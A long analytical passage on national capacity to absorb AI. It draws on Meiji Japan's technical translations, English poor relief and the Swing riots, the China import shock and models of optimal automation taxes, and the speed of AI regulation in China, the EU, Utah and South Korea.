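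To test whether the translations mattered, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had the most to learn from British technology. They compared the words in English technical manuals for each industry with the words in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Their measure for industry i is

relevance of industry i = (P · Mᵢ) / (‖P‖ ‖Mᵢ‖)

where P is a list of how often each word or two-word phrase appears in the patents, Mᵢ is the same list for the industry's manuals, and both lists give more weight to distinctive terms. The score is 0 if the two sets of texts have no terms in common and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored about 0.15 and lead only about 0.01. Because the manuals are in English, the score doesn't depend on which books the Japanese government chose to translate.

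Juhász and colleagues found that high-scoring industries grew faster in Japan, but only after the books became available, as would be expected if access to technical knowledge was important. Between the early 1880s and about 1910, if a Japanese industry scored one standard deviation higher, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The pattern was similar but weaker in countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages, and it did not appear in other poor countries.

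The timing also fits. Between 1875 and 1880, exports grew more slowly in the high-scoring Japanese industries than in the others. The relationship turned positive around 1890 and was statistically clear by 1895. That was 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the Meiji Restoration, so neither event easily explains the change.

However, the test cannot completely separate the effect of the books from that of the schools. Boys' attendance rose from 58% in 1879 to 91% in 1890, so a better-educated generation was starting work at about the time the books appeared. The high-scoring industries may also have gained more from educated workers. The score accounts for only about 11% of the variation in export growth between Japanese industries. It is safer to credit the whole program than the translations alone. This distinction hardly matters for a theory of absorption, because the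 government was responsible for both the books and the schools.

Meiji Japan is therefore better evidence than Ding's cases that a state can deliberately build its ability to absorb technology, but weaker evidence that the state needs public consent to do so. Many parents refused to send their children to the new schools, and the government largely overcame their resistance through pressure.

China tried something similar after 1949. The number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but income per head was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies, including the Great Leap Forward, and conclude that making technical knowledge available is necessary for industrial development but not sufficient.

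### Objections to Ding's theory

Ding tests whether a country can train enough people to use a technology, not whether it can manage the disruption that follows. He told Schneider that he concentrates on human capital partly because vested interests are hard to measure and may differ from one industry to another. His explanation of Britain's success does not depend on how it dealt with machine-breaking or poor relief, nor does his explanation of its later decline depend on its electricity laws. The cases therefore support only the adoption half of the claim about absorptive governance capacity. They do not show whether a country with plenty of engineers would have done as well if it had neglected the workers whom machines replaced.

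In Drezner and colleagues, Drezner makes the related complaint that Ding's book is "devoid of politics". Even a technology that makes a country richer leaves some people worse off, and Drezner finds little in the book about how governments should deal with them. Ding agrees that the politics needs more research. He suggests that diffusion policies may be hard to pass partly because their benefits are spread over many people who have no strong reason to organize, while support for a leading industry helps a smaller group that can lobby for it.

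Another weakness is that three industrial revolutions, with only two changes of leadership, are too few cases to rule out many other explanations. Ding partly addresses this with a statistical chapter on software engineering skills and the spread of computers in a larger group of countries. That chapter can support the link between skills and diffusion, but it adds little evidence for the link between diffusion and great-power status, because there have been so few changes of leadership to study.

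Wei and Solingen point out that Ding does not say in advance which institutions make skill infrastructure effective. This risks circular reasoning, because if a country's institutions count as good because the technology spread, they cannot also explain why it spread. Ding concedes that he does not specify the right institutions, which have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but he says their function has always been to broaden and standardize the engineering knowledge a technology requires. That helps, but a prediction about AI would need a measure of this function that doesn't use adoption itself.

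Scholars also disagree about which technologies are general-purpose, and Drezner argues that people can identify them only in hindsight. Ding's first two historical cases rely mainly on iron machinery and interchangeable manufacturing, rather than the usual examples of steam and electricity. A researcher who can choose the technology after seeing which country won can more easily make the theory fit. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many different kinds of patents mention a technology. By such measures, AI looks more general than biotechnology or blockchain. The objection is therefore more serious for the historical cases than for the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology.

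Economic success might also cause wide diffusion, rather than the reverse. Ding told The Wire China that richer countries usually adopt new technologies faster. His Japanese case is a partial answer, since Japan was almost as rich as the United States and still fell behind in its use of computers. Meiji Japan is a better answer, because it was poor when the government started its program, and rapid industrial growth came later.

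Wei and Solingen raise a different version of this problem, asking whether countries spread technology because they already want to be powerful. Meiji Japan partly supports this suspicion. Its leaders had seen China lose the First Opium War and wanted Western knowledge to strengthen their own state. Ambition may have come first, with diffusion as the means. Diffusion would still matter, but a government that copied Japan's schools and dictionaries without the same motivation might get less from them.

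Seow, a historian of technology, draws attention to maintenance. The number of firms or households that have a technology is weak evidence of whether they can keep it working. This is a gap in the historical evidence, because absorptive governance capacity includes the ability to keep using a technology. A country could adopt AI quickly and then lose much of the benefit because nobody updates or repairs the systems.

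### Whether AI spreads too fast for the comparison

Ding says that major technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society. Juhász and colleagues cite an average delay of 45 years between the invention of a technology and its adoption in a given country. But AI has reached firms in many countries within a few years. If a long delay gave earlier followers time to catch up, history may be a poor guide to AI.

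Part of the difference between AI and electricity comes from what people count as adoption. *Technology Diffusion* (2022) warns that measures of whether a country has a technology do not show how intensively people use it. AI has clearly reached countries faster than electricity did, but the difference in intensity of use is smaller, because most firms that have AI still use it only lightly. A firm that adds a chatbot without changing how it works resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that carried power to its machines.

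Still, reorganization should be quicker this time, because most offices can change their software without putting up a new building. Schneider adds that today's economies already have national markets and venture capital, which earlier economies still had to develop. Competition could also shorten the delay if firms that reorganize around AI start to take customers from those that don't.

AI may also reduce the need for the skills that Ding considers decisive. Unlike electric motors, AI systems can write software and explain to people how to use it. Ding recommended training many more ordinary AI engineers to adapt existing models to particular industries, but countries may need fewer of them if AI agents can do much of that work. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. A country with weak technical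 education could then catch up faster than Ding's theory predicts. But the leader could also turn a new model into economic gains sooner, before followers had access to anything similar.

Ding expects the old pattern to hold. He argues that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, partly because it has more institutions that can train people. He told The Wire China that, by one count, 159 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, compared with 29 in China. If AI can replace much of the expertise these institutions teach, this advantage will matter less than he thinks.

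Faster diffusion makes the untested half of the argument more important. When a technology takes forty years to spread, many workers who learned the old methods can retire before it reaches them, and younger people can train for something else. If it takes ten years, far more people will have to change occupations mid-career. Schneider worries that the public or particular industries might reject AI if change comes too quickly, and that legislators would then block uses that could have made everyone better off. This could happen even in a country with excellent engineers, and training more of them would do little to prevent it.

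## Labor transitions and how displacement leads to new work or unrest

A country with plenty of engineers can still fail to absorb a technology if the workers it displaces cannot find new jobs. How many of them find work, and how soon, affects both how much the country gains from the technology and how strongly people oppose it. The evidence comes from riots in industrializing England, American workers hurt by competition from Chinese imports, and economic models of how fast a country should automate.

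### From a lost job to resistance

A worker whose job disappears loses income at once but usually needs time to find comparable work. Some move to another occupation or town, some live on savings or benefits while hoping the old work will return, and others fight the change through strikes, votes, lawsuits or violence. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) describes this choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice".

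Resistance can do harm beyond its direct damage, because it may discourage other employers from buying machines and inventors from designing them. *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (Greif and Iyigun, 2012) gives the example of John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving. Kay began making shuttles in Colchester in 1733, and within months the town's weavers petitioned the king to stop him. Kay later moved to France.

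A state can intervene at each stage:

| Stage | What makes it worse | What a state can change |
|---|---|---|
| The job goes | Many similar jobs go at once | The pace of adoption, through taxes, subsidies or advance notice |
| Income falls | Workers have few savings and cannot borrow | Unemployment benefits, wage insurance, loans |
| The worker tries to move | Skills don't transfer, or the new jobs are far away | Training, job placement, housing, transport |
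| The worker waits | Training places are full, or help stops when people leave the area | The number of places, time limits, benefits that people can take with them |
| The worker resists | There is no other work and no legal way to object | Compensation, bargaining rights, policing |
| Employers hold back | They expect more trouble | Protection of property, promises to workers that people believe |

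These measures depend on each other. A year of benefits is much more useful if there is a job at the end of it, and a good training program may stop working well if automation leads to a decade's worth of applicants in two years.

### Poor relief and riots in England

England gave its poor unusually generous support during industrialization. Under the Old Poor Law, which lasted from 1601 to 1834, every parish had to tax property to fund relief, and the destitute had a legal right to it. In the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per head on relief as France. By 1803 relief cost about 1.7% of GDP.

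Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth*, suggest that such a system could have helped England industrialize by making failure less frightening for people who tried something new and by giving those who lost out less reason to respond with violence.

To test the second idea, Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, used data on poor relief in 39 English counties for six years between 1685 and 1815. They compared each figure with the number of food riots in the county over the following years, up to 1830. After allowing for differences in population, wealth, region and dependence on markets, they found that a county with one standard deviation more relief per head had about half as many food riots.

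This result depends heavily on the method. Relief and riots both increased over time, and when Greif and Iyigun allowed for changes that affected every county in the same period, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The relationship reappeared when they left out the last period. Up to 1814, a one-standard-deviation increase in relief was associated with nearly 60% fewer riots, although this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. After 1815, counties that provided more relief had more riots.

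Greif and Iyigun conclude that relief kept the peace for more than a century but that this effect faded around 1800, for two reasons. First, from some point between the 1780s and the 1820s, more relief went with faster population growth, as Thomas Malthus had argued it would, and a larger population meant more competition for work. Second, officials had become less interested in using relief to maintain order. A simpler possible explanation for the years after 1815 is that hard times increased both riots and the need for relief. Greif and Iyigun recognize that parishes tended to spend more after bad harvests and riots, which would make relief look less calming than it was.

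Food riots are also an imperfect measure of anger about machines. Of 101 significant riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, 21 were about food and only 13 were about new technology. More relief was associated with more protests about land and enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property. So the study is better evidence that relief can calm hungry people than that it can help workers accept losing their trade.

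The evidence on innovation is weaker still. In the 2012 paper, Greif and Iyigun counted patents by the county where the inventor lived. Counties with more relief had more patents, and the relationship was statistically significant in some tests. The abstract also states that riots reduced innovation, but the effect estimated in the paper is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The patent records they used begin in 1797, just as the calming effect of relief was fading. If relief encouraged invention in those years, it probably did so by making risks easier to bear rather than by preventing riots.

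They found a similar pattern across 17 European states. Those with better relief systems tended to have more exhibits and awards at the international exhibitions of 1851 and 1876. But richer states could afford both relief and inventors, so this comparison is weak evidence against the objection that absorptive governance capacity is just a measure of wealth.

### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

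Caprettini and Voth studied a case in which English farm laborers attacked threshing machines. Threshing, or separating grain from its husks, provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Farmers bought more of the machines after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began to riot, and by 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest across 45 counties. Many of the threatening letters sent to landlords were signed "Captain Swing", a mythical figure. The army put down the revolt, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

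No official record shows who owned a threshing machine, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually for farms being sold or rented. They added machines listed in government surveys of agriculture and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no known machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

That comparison alone does not show that machines caused riots, because farmers might have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or some other feature of a parish might have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, but they had been no more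 peaceful than other parishes before 1830. Since the difference in unrest was new, heavy soil probably reduced riots by limiting the use of machines.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the simple comparison, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. The estimate based on soil is more than 6 riots per machine. The gap is partly because newspapers recorded only a small share of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. Each machine in the data probably represents several others, so the larger estimate is not a good guide to the effect of one machine.

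Having somewhere else to work made a large difference. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers. In the closer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where enclosure had taken away the common land on which laborers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in the smaller groups. Still, the results support the idea that the same machine can be much more disruptive in one place than in another.

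Caprettini and Voth (2018) also reported in an earlier policy brief, *Rage against the machines*, that farmers in areas with riots later avoided new machines of all kinds, and that patenting was lower near the unrest. According to the abstract of a working paper, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, this slowdown lasted decades. If that is right, a country that handles displacement badly can fall behind in the next technology as well as the current one. But neither result appears in the main text of the later journal article, so both deserve less weight than the findings on soil.

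The brief also reports that the link between machines and riots was weaker in parishes with more generous poor relief. This seems to contradict Greif and Iyigun, who found more riots in counties with more relief after 1815. The two findings could both be true if relief was highest in the poorest and angriest places but still softened the effect of each new machine there.

England in 1830 was a severe case of labor displacement. Caprettini and Voth write that threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most counties, and that threshing machines created no skilled jobs, since horses, women and boys could operate them. They contrast this with more recent technologies, which displaced smaller groups more gradually and often created demand for skilled workers. AI could follow either pattern.

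### Chinese imports and American workers

Rich countries now have unemployment benefits and job centers, but many displaced workers still recover slowly. The best-known recent example is the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports into the United States from the 1990s. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that the average worker in an exposed industry lost about half a year's pay in total between 1992 and 2007, compared with similar workers elsewhere. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) uses this finding as evidence.

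Autor and colleagues used social security records, which let them follow people after they changed jobs. They used the growth of the same Chinese imports in other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from problems within American industry. Workers exposed to this competition had not been falling behind before 1991. Even within a broad industry such as clothing, the losses fell on people who had specialized in the particular products that China began to export. Apparently they could not easily switch to making similar products.

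Lehr and Restrepo estimate that imports from China made the American workers they displaced worse off by the equivalent of 10–12% of their consumption, and made other American workers better off by 0.6%. The displaced workers were only 1.6% of the workforce, so if both groups spent about the same per person, the total gains were roughly three times the total losses. The workers who gained could therefore have fully compensated the displaced workers and kept most of their gains, but the displaced workers received very little compensation.

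Trade Adjustment Assistance, a United States program for workers displaced by trade, offered longer unemployment benefits, subsidized retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the pay cut when someone takes a worse-paid job. For every dollar that workers lost because of trade, payments from the program rose by less than one cent, and all government transfers together rose by about ten cents. Workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and Lehr and Restrepo describe the process of deciding this as costly, noisy and subjective.

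These figures show that the program failed to reach most of the people it was for, but they don't measure whether retraining helped those who received it. A similar program for AI could miss even more people, because it will often be harder to prove that software caused a job loss than that imports did. For example, a firm may adopt AI, reorganize and lose customers in the same year.

Denmark's "flexicurity" avoids this problem by supporting unemployed workers regardless of why their jobs disappeared. Employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, and the unemployed receive generous benefits for a limited time but must look for work or take part in training. Because the state protects the worker's income and not the job, employers remain free to adopt new technology. This combination is attractive for a country that wants both rapid adoption and public consent.

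Denmark's system is also expensive, and the training may be its least reliable part. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) cites research in which programs to move the unemployed into work often had mixed results or unintended effects. Denmark's overall employment record doesn't show how well its training works, because the benefits and easy hiring operate at the same time.

### How fast to automate when workers move slowly

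If workers take decades to recover, a government might want to slow automation until more of them have moved to other jobs. Lehr and Restrepo built a model to calculate how much to slow it. In the model, workers start out in different groups of jobs, and a new technology begins to do the work of some groups more cheaply, which lowers wages there. Affected workers move at a constant rate of α per year to jobs that the technology has not disrupted, so the proportion still in their old jobs after t years is e^(−αt).

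They chose α to match real workers' losses. For the automation of routine work, such as clerical and production jobs, they used research by the economist Matias Cortes, which found that people who held these jobs in 1985 had 16% lower wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers. The resulting rates are very low. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula and leave out retirement.

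| Case | Share moving each year | Still in the old jobs after ten years | Years until half have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, United States | 1.8% | 84% | 39 |
| Routine jobs, United States | 2.7% | 76% | 26 |
| Trade reform, Colombia | 3% | 74% | 23 |

Retirement speeds up this adjustment. In the model, 2% of workers retire each year, and the young people who replace them start in undisrupted jobs. With retirement included, half of the workforce in routine jobs turns over in about 15 years. New workers starting in other occupations account for almost as much of the adjustment as existing workers changing occupation.

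The government in the model can tax the new technology and share the revenue equally among households. At any given time, the best tax on the technology that replaces job j is

τⱼ = Σᵢ (ℓᵢwᵢ / mⱼ) × (χᵢ/χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ ln wᵢ / ∂ ln kⱼ)

The sum covers every group of jobs i. The first factor compares the total wages of the workers in that group (ℓᵢ workers earning wᵢ each) with spending on the technology, mⱼ. The second compares χᵢ, the social value of giving those workers one more dollar, with χ̄, the average for everyone, so it is large when they have had to cut their spending a lot. The third is the percentage by which their wage falls when use of the technology, kⱼ, rises by 1%. The tax should therefore be high when many workers are still in the old jobs, when they badly need the money and when slowing the technology would protect their wages.

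Some invented numbers show how the tax changes over time. Suppose the affected workers' total wages equal spending on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 40% more to them than to the average person, and 1% more use of the technology lowers their wage by 0.2%. Their part of the tax is 1 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If half of them later leave and spending on the technology doubles, with nothing else changed, the ratio of their wages to spending falls to a quarter and their part of the tax falls to 2%. It reaches zero when everyone has moved.

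Beraja and Zorzi reach a similar policy for a different reason. Lehr and Restrepo justify the tax by the value of helping people who have lost income. Beraja and Zorzi argue that automation can be too fast even if the government does not care about inequality at all. A displaced worker expects to earn more after finding a new job and would like to borrow against that income, but banks are reluctant to lend to the unemployed. The worker then values money now much more than money later, compared with the firm that decides when to automate. In symbols, this is the case when

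e^(−ρt) u′(cₜ) / u′(c₀) < Qₜ

Here u′(c) is the value of a little more spending to a worker who already spends c, ρ is the worker's impatience, and Qₜ is what the firm would pay today for a dollar in year t. Suppose ρ and the interest rate are both 3%, the worker's spending will rise by 20% over five years, and u′(c) is 1/c². The firm then values a dollar in five years at 86 cents, but the worker values it at only 60. Workers lose wages before most of the output gains from automation arrive. Firms ignore how their decisions affect these workers when money is tightest, so they automate too quickly.

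The two models give taxes of roughly the same size:

| | Lehr and Restrepo, routine jobs | Lehr and Restrepo, Chinese imports | Beraja and Zorzi, automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax at the start | 7–16% | 6–15% | About 5%, rising to 7% |
| Later tax | 2.5% after about 25 years in the most cautious case | 2% after about 14 years in the most cautious case | About zero after 25 years |
| Gain for displaced workers | 2–4 points | 1–3 points | 0.80% |
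| Loss for other workers | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points | 0.19% |

Gains and losses are measured in lifetime consumption. Lehr and Restrepo's ranges mostly reflect how easily households can save, borrow and share risks. When households can save, the best policy holds off the new technology almost completely for the first four or five years, which in effect announces it in advance and gives workers time to prepare.

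Beraja and Zorzi's policy raises welfare for society as a whole by 0.20%. In an earlier draft with the same title, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated the gain at about 4%. They changed the model considerably between versions, and the twentyfold difference is a good reason to rely more on the finding that welfare rises than on the exact figure.

Neither model supports slowing down research. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that if automation technology had improved 50% more slowly, with no tax, welfare would have been 0.42% lower. A small tax discourages only the uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, and it raises revenue that the government can share out. Slower progress leaves every user with a worse machine and raises no revenue. In their model, faster technical progress always makes society better off when the best tax is in place. A country could therefore try to lead at the frontier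 and still control how quickly AI replaces workers at home.

### What a slower pace would cost in a race

These models leave out competition between countries. Beraja and Zorzi's tax lengthens the time needed to complete half of the automation from 16 years to 22. If automation approaches its final level at a steady rate, a country with the tax will have completed 27% of it after ten years, instead of 35%. Without the tax, it would have reached 27% after a little over seven years, so the tax puts it nearly three years behind. This delay is as long as the leader's head start in the earlier illustration, where the follower sometimes took decades to catch up.

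Lehr and Restrepo also assume that technology improves at the same rate however much people use it. If firms learn by using AI, a tax on its use slows that learning, and Lehr and Restrepo accept that their tax would then have to be set against a subsidy. But neither model includes strikes, riots or bans, and the country could end up ahead if a slower start prevents a backlash like the one that may have kept machines off English farms after 1830. A slower start would also give the government time to learn about AI's other harms.

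Gradual change is also politically vulnerable. In 1990 Colombia began to remove high tariffs that had protected its manufacturers. The government first planned to do this slowly, but it cut effective tariffs by 45 percentage points in two years because it feared that firms would not believe in a gradual reform and that opponents would have time to stop it. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a quarter of the original protection should have remained after ten years, and that such a quick change would have made sense only if about 20% of workers could move each year, instead of 3%. But they assume that the government would have kept its promise to continue the reform. A slow schedule does little good if the next government can cancel it, so a state whose promises people believe has more choice about its pace.

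### Whether generous support keeps people from moving

A common objection to helping displaced workers is that it gives them less reason to find new work. If so, a generous country might end up with more people stuck in declining jobs and absorb AI more slowly than a harsh one.

A tax that props up wages in the old jobs makes leaving them less attractive, so Lehr and Restrepo recalculated the policy for cases in which it would reduce workers' efforts to move by 10%, 20% or 50%. The tax was still worthwhile at first, because few people can move in the early years whatever the incentive, but it had to end sooner. In some cases the government should even subsidize automation later, to increase the reward for moving. This suggests that help should be generous at first and have a definite end that workers know about in advance.

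They are more doubtful about expanding ordinary benefits. A government that cannot tell who lost income to automation has to offer everyone the same terms, and some of the much larger number of people unaffected by automation will then work less. In the model, the best response to automation raises the marginal income tax rate, which stands for the generosity of the whole safety net, by only about one percentage point. But American taxes and benefits already cover around 17% of lost income, which makes the best tax on automation lower and shorter-lived, so the safety net and the automation tax can partly replace each other.

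Targeted cash payments would do better than either, if the government could identify the right recipients. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to pay the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000 to match the benefit of their tax, and that the total would be orders of magnitude larger than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

Too little support can also distort people's choices. A worker with no savings may have to take the first available job, even if six months of training would lead to a much better one. Beraja and Zorzi find that workers who cannot borrow rely too much on changing occupation as a form of insurance. In the 2022 draft, too many workers changed occupation when the time out of work between jobs was short, and too few did when it was long. A country therefore can't judge its support only by how quickly people leave the unemployment rolls.

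The conditions a state attaches to support may matter as much as the amount. Under the Old Poor Law, people had a right to relief only in their home parish, and other parishes could send them back. This probably discouraged laborers to some extent from moving to the growing towns, but practice was looser than the law. Greif and Iyigun report that in 1803 more than 16% of the people on relief outside London came from another parish, and the share in London was over twice as high. Support that people can take with them is less likely to hold them in a declining area, and the riots of 1830 were worst where laborers had no thriving town nearby to move to.

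### Displacement by AI

AI does not yet seem to have displaced workers on the scale of the China shock, since most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment. If it does, some workers who find new jobs may have to move again, because AI may be able to do many of the same tasks there. In the models' terms, they would have moved from one disrupted group of jobs to another. A government that looked only at re-employment would therefore overestimate how well the transition was going.

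Layoff counts could also be misleading. If about 2% of an occupation's workers retire each year, as in Lehr and Restrepo's model, employers can shrink it by that much each year without layoffs if they do not replace the retirees. This would hurt people looking for a first job, who do not appear in layoff counts and often cannot claim unemployment benefits because they have not worked before.

AI could create a serious problem for the whole transition if it takes over the simpler tasks that firms give to beginners in many occupations at once. New workers can usually avoid a declining occupation by starting in another, which is why generational change accounts for so much of the adjustment in the model. In this case, they may have no undisrupted occupation to enter. Programs for experienced workers who lose their jobs, such as Trade Adjustment Assistance, would not help these young people.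 A country would need ways to give them their first few years of experience, perhaps through apprenticeships or subsidized junior posts, or it could run short of experienced workers later.

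## Regulatory agility and how quickly rules can be made and corrected

Programs for displaced workers depend on rules about who qualifies and for how long. Governments rarely get such rules right the first time, and the same is true of rules on AI itself. The harm from a bad or missing rule depends partly on how long the state takes to notice and fix it.

### From a harm to a working rule

A government has to detect a harm, decide what to do about it, enforce the decision and revise it if it fails. Regulators may not hear of a harm for months because only the company that caused it knows about it. Legislators may agree that something is wrong but argue for years over the remedy. An agency may have a good law to enforce but nobody who can inspect the systems it covers. A useless rule may survive because nobody is responsible for checking whether it works.

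Some invented numbers show how speed and accuracy trade off. Suppose a state takes L months to bring a new rule into force, each attempt has a probability q of working, and the state needs R months to notice a failure and start again. The average time until it has a rule that works is

L/q + R(1 − q)/q

A careful state takes 24 months per attempt and is right 90% of the time. A hasty state takes 6 months and is right 30% of the time. If both notice failures within three months, both need 27 months on average. If they notice within one month, the hasty state needs only 22 months. But if noticing takes a year, the hasty state needs 48 months and the careful one 28. The hasty state also puts its firms through more than two failed rules on average. Fast rule-making therefore helps mainly when a state finds out quickly that a rule has failed. (A state that learns from each failure would do better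 than the formula suggests.)

Regulatory agility is separate from how strict the rules are. A government can show it by dropping a pointless licensing requirement within months or by banning a dangerous product just as quickly. A government with hardly any AI rules may still be very slow to make one when it needs to.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Gary Marchant and colleagues helped popularize it in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. AI is an extreme case. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of using an AI system of a given quality fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024. A rule written for a few expensive systems could soon have to cover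 a very large number of cheap ones.

Waiting for more evidence can make a technology harder to regulate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but its harms are then hard to foresee. By the time people understand the harms, the technology may be so widely used that changing it is expensive.

General laws can reduce this problem because they don't depend on the details of a technology. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to restrict ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release and sooner than any new law could have taken effect. The service returned in April after OpenAI made changes.

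Governments have several tools for shortening the process. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed, so officials can see problems before wide release. But firms usually volunteer for sandboxes, and a small trial is unlikely to reveal rare failures. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This is meant to force a review, but legislators may renew the law without looking at how it has worked.

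Utah's AI law, which took effect in May 2024, required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, set up a state office to run a kind of regulatory sandbox, and was due to expire after a year. In 2025 the legislature extended the law to 2027 and narrowed the disclosure requirement.

Incident reporting laws speed up detection by requiring companies to tell the government when something goes wrong, but much depends on what counts as an incident. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", a term that mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A company that accidentally broke into a government website would probably not have to report it under this law.

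Prabhakar and colleagues note that agencies need technical staff who can test an AI system before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to change or retire it. Without them, a regulator has to rely on the company's account of what happened.

### Steamboat boilers and electric lighting

People often cite two nineteenth-century laws, somewhat inaccurately, as examples of good and bad regulation. They credit a US law with making steamboats safer and blame a British law for holding back electricity.

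Boilers were exploding on American steamboats by 1816. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate the causes, and in 1838 Congress required regular inspections. But local judges appointed the inspectors, boat owners paid them for each inspection, and the law did not define a safe boiler. In 1852 Congress replaced this system with pressure limits, standard tests, licensed engineers and a salaried inspection service.

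In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke judged the 1838 steamboat law a failure and credited the 1852 law with reducing deaths. The first law came about 22 years after the early explosions, and the correction took another 14. The harm was very easy to detect, but deciding what to do took time, and weak enforcement caused further delay.

Even the success of the 1852 law is hard to measure, because boilers were improving and railroads were taking passengers from the rivers. The law also did not prevent the *Sultana* disaster of 1865, in which a boiler explosion on an overcrowded steamboat killed more than a thousand people. Still, comparing the two laws suggests that the quality of inspection mattered more than having a law at all.

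Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let local authorities buy out a private electricity company after 21 years for the value of its equipment, with nothing for future profits. Investors had reason to fear that they would lose the business just as it became profitable. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years, and electricity supply then grew faster.

The Act probably discouraged some investment, as the timing suggests, but other things also changed in those years. A speculative boom in electric lighting shares collapsed soon after the Act passed, and the technology improved during the 1880s. Ian Byatt, in *The British Electrical Industry 1875–1914* (1979), gave more weight to Britain's cheap gas, which made electric light poor value for most customers. Repealing the Act in 1883 might not have made much difference.

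Parliament also corrected this mistake in six years, less than half the time Congress took to deal with boilers. A more lasting problem was that British law favored small local networks, which often used incompatible systems. Parliament did not create a body to build a national grid until 1926.

### How quickly governments have made AI rules

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 gives a common starting point for comparing rules on generative AI, but only a rough one because some governments had begun work earlier.

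| | Binding rules take effect | Months after ChatGPT | Early correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI services | August 2023 | 8.5 | Regulators softened the draft after three months |
| Utah, disclosure | May 2024 | 17 | Legislature narrowed the duty after a year |
| European Union, general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 | Amendments to other parts of the Act in July 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 38 | Grace period of at least a year before fines |

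**China** made AI rules quickly, partly because its internet regulator can issue them without a vote in the legislature and partly because it had already written related ones. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and it finished rules on synthetic images, audio and text days before ChatGPT appeared. The April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required providers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate. The final version required only that they take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. In 2025 China added detailed rules for labeling AI-generated content.

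This record shows that China can write rules quickly and respond to objections. Hutagalung also presents it as proof that governance can keep pace with innovation, but offers no evidence that the rules reduced harm. Failures may be harder to detect in China because the state restricts the press.

The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, due to apply on August 2, 2026.

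The European Union postponed high-risk duties in its AI Act that were due to apply on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies needed to check compliance. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026. The correction therefore took just over eight months and arrived six days before the deadline. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, reports that one large group of high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, more than six and a half years after the AI Act was first proposed.

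The EU postponed these duties before it had seen them in use. It learned that companies and regulators weren't ready, but not whether the duties would protect anyone.

The same regulation also includes a rule that was made much faster. Around the start of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok were producing sexualized images of real people without their consent. As Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports, negotiators agreed in May to ban such "nudification", and Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. It covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The EU could move quickly because the harm was obvious, the ban was narrow, and a bill to amend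 the Act was already under way.

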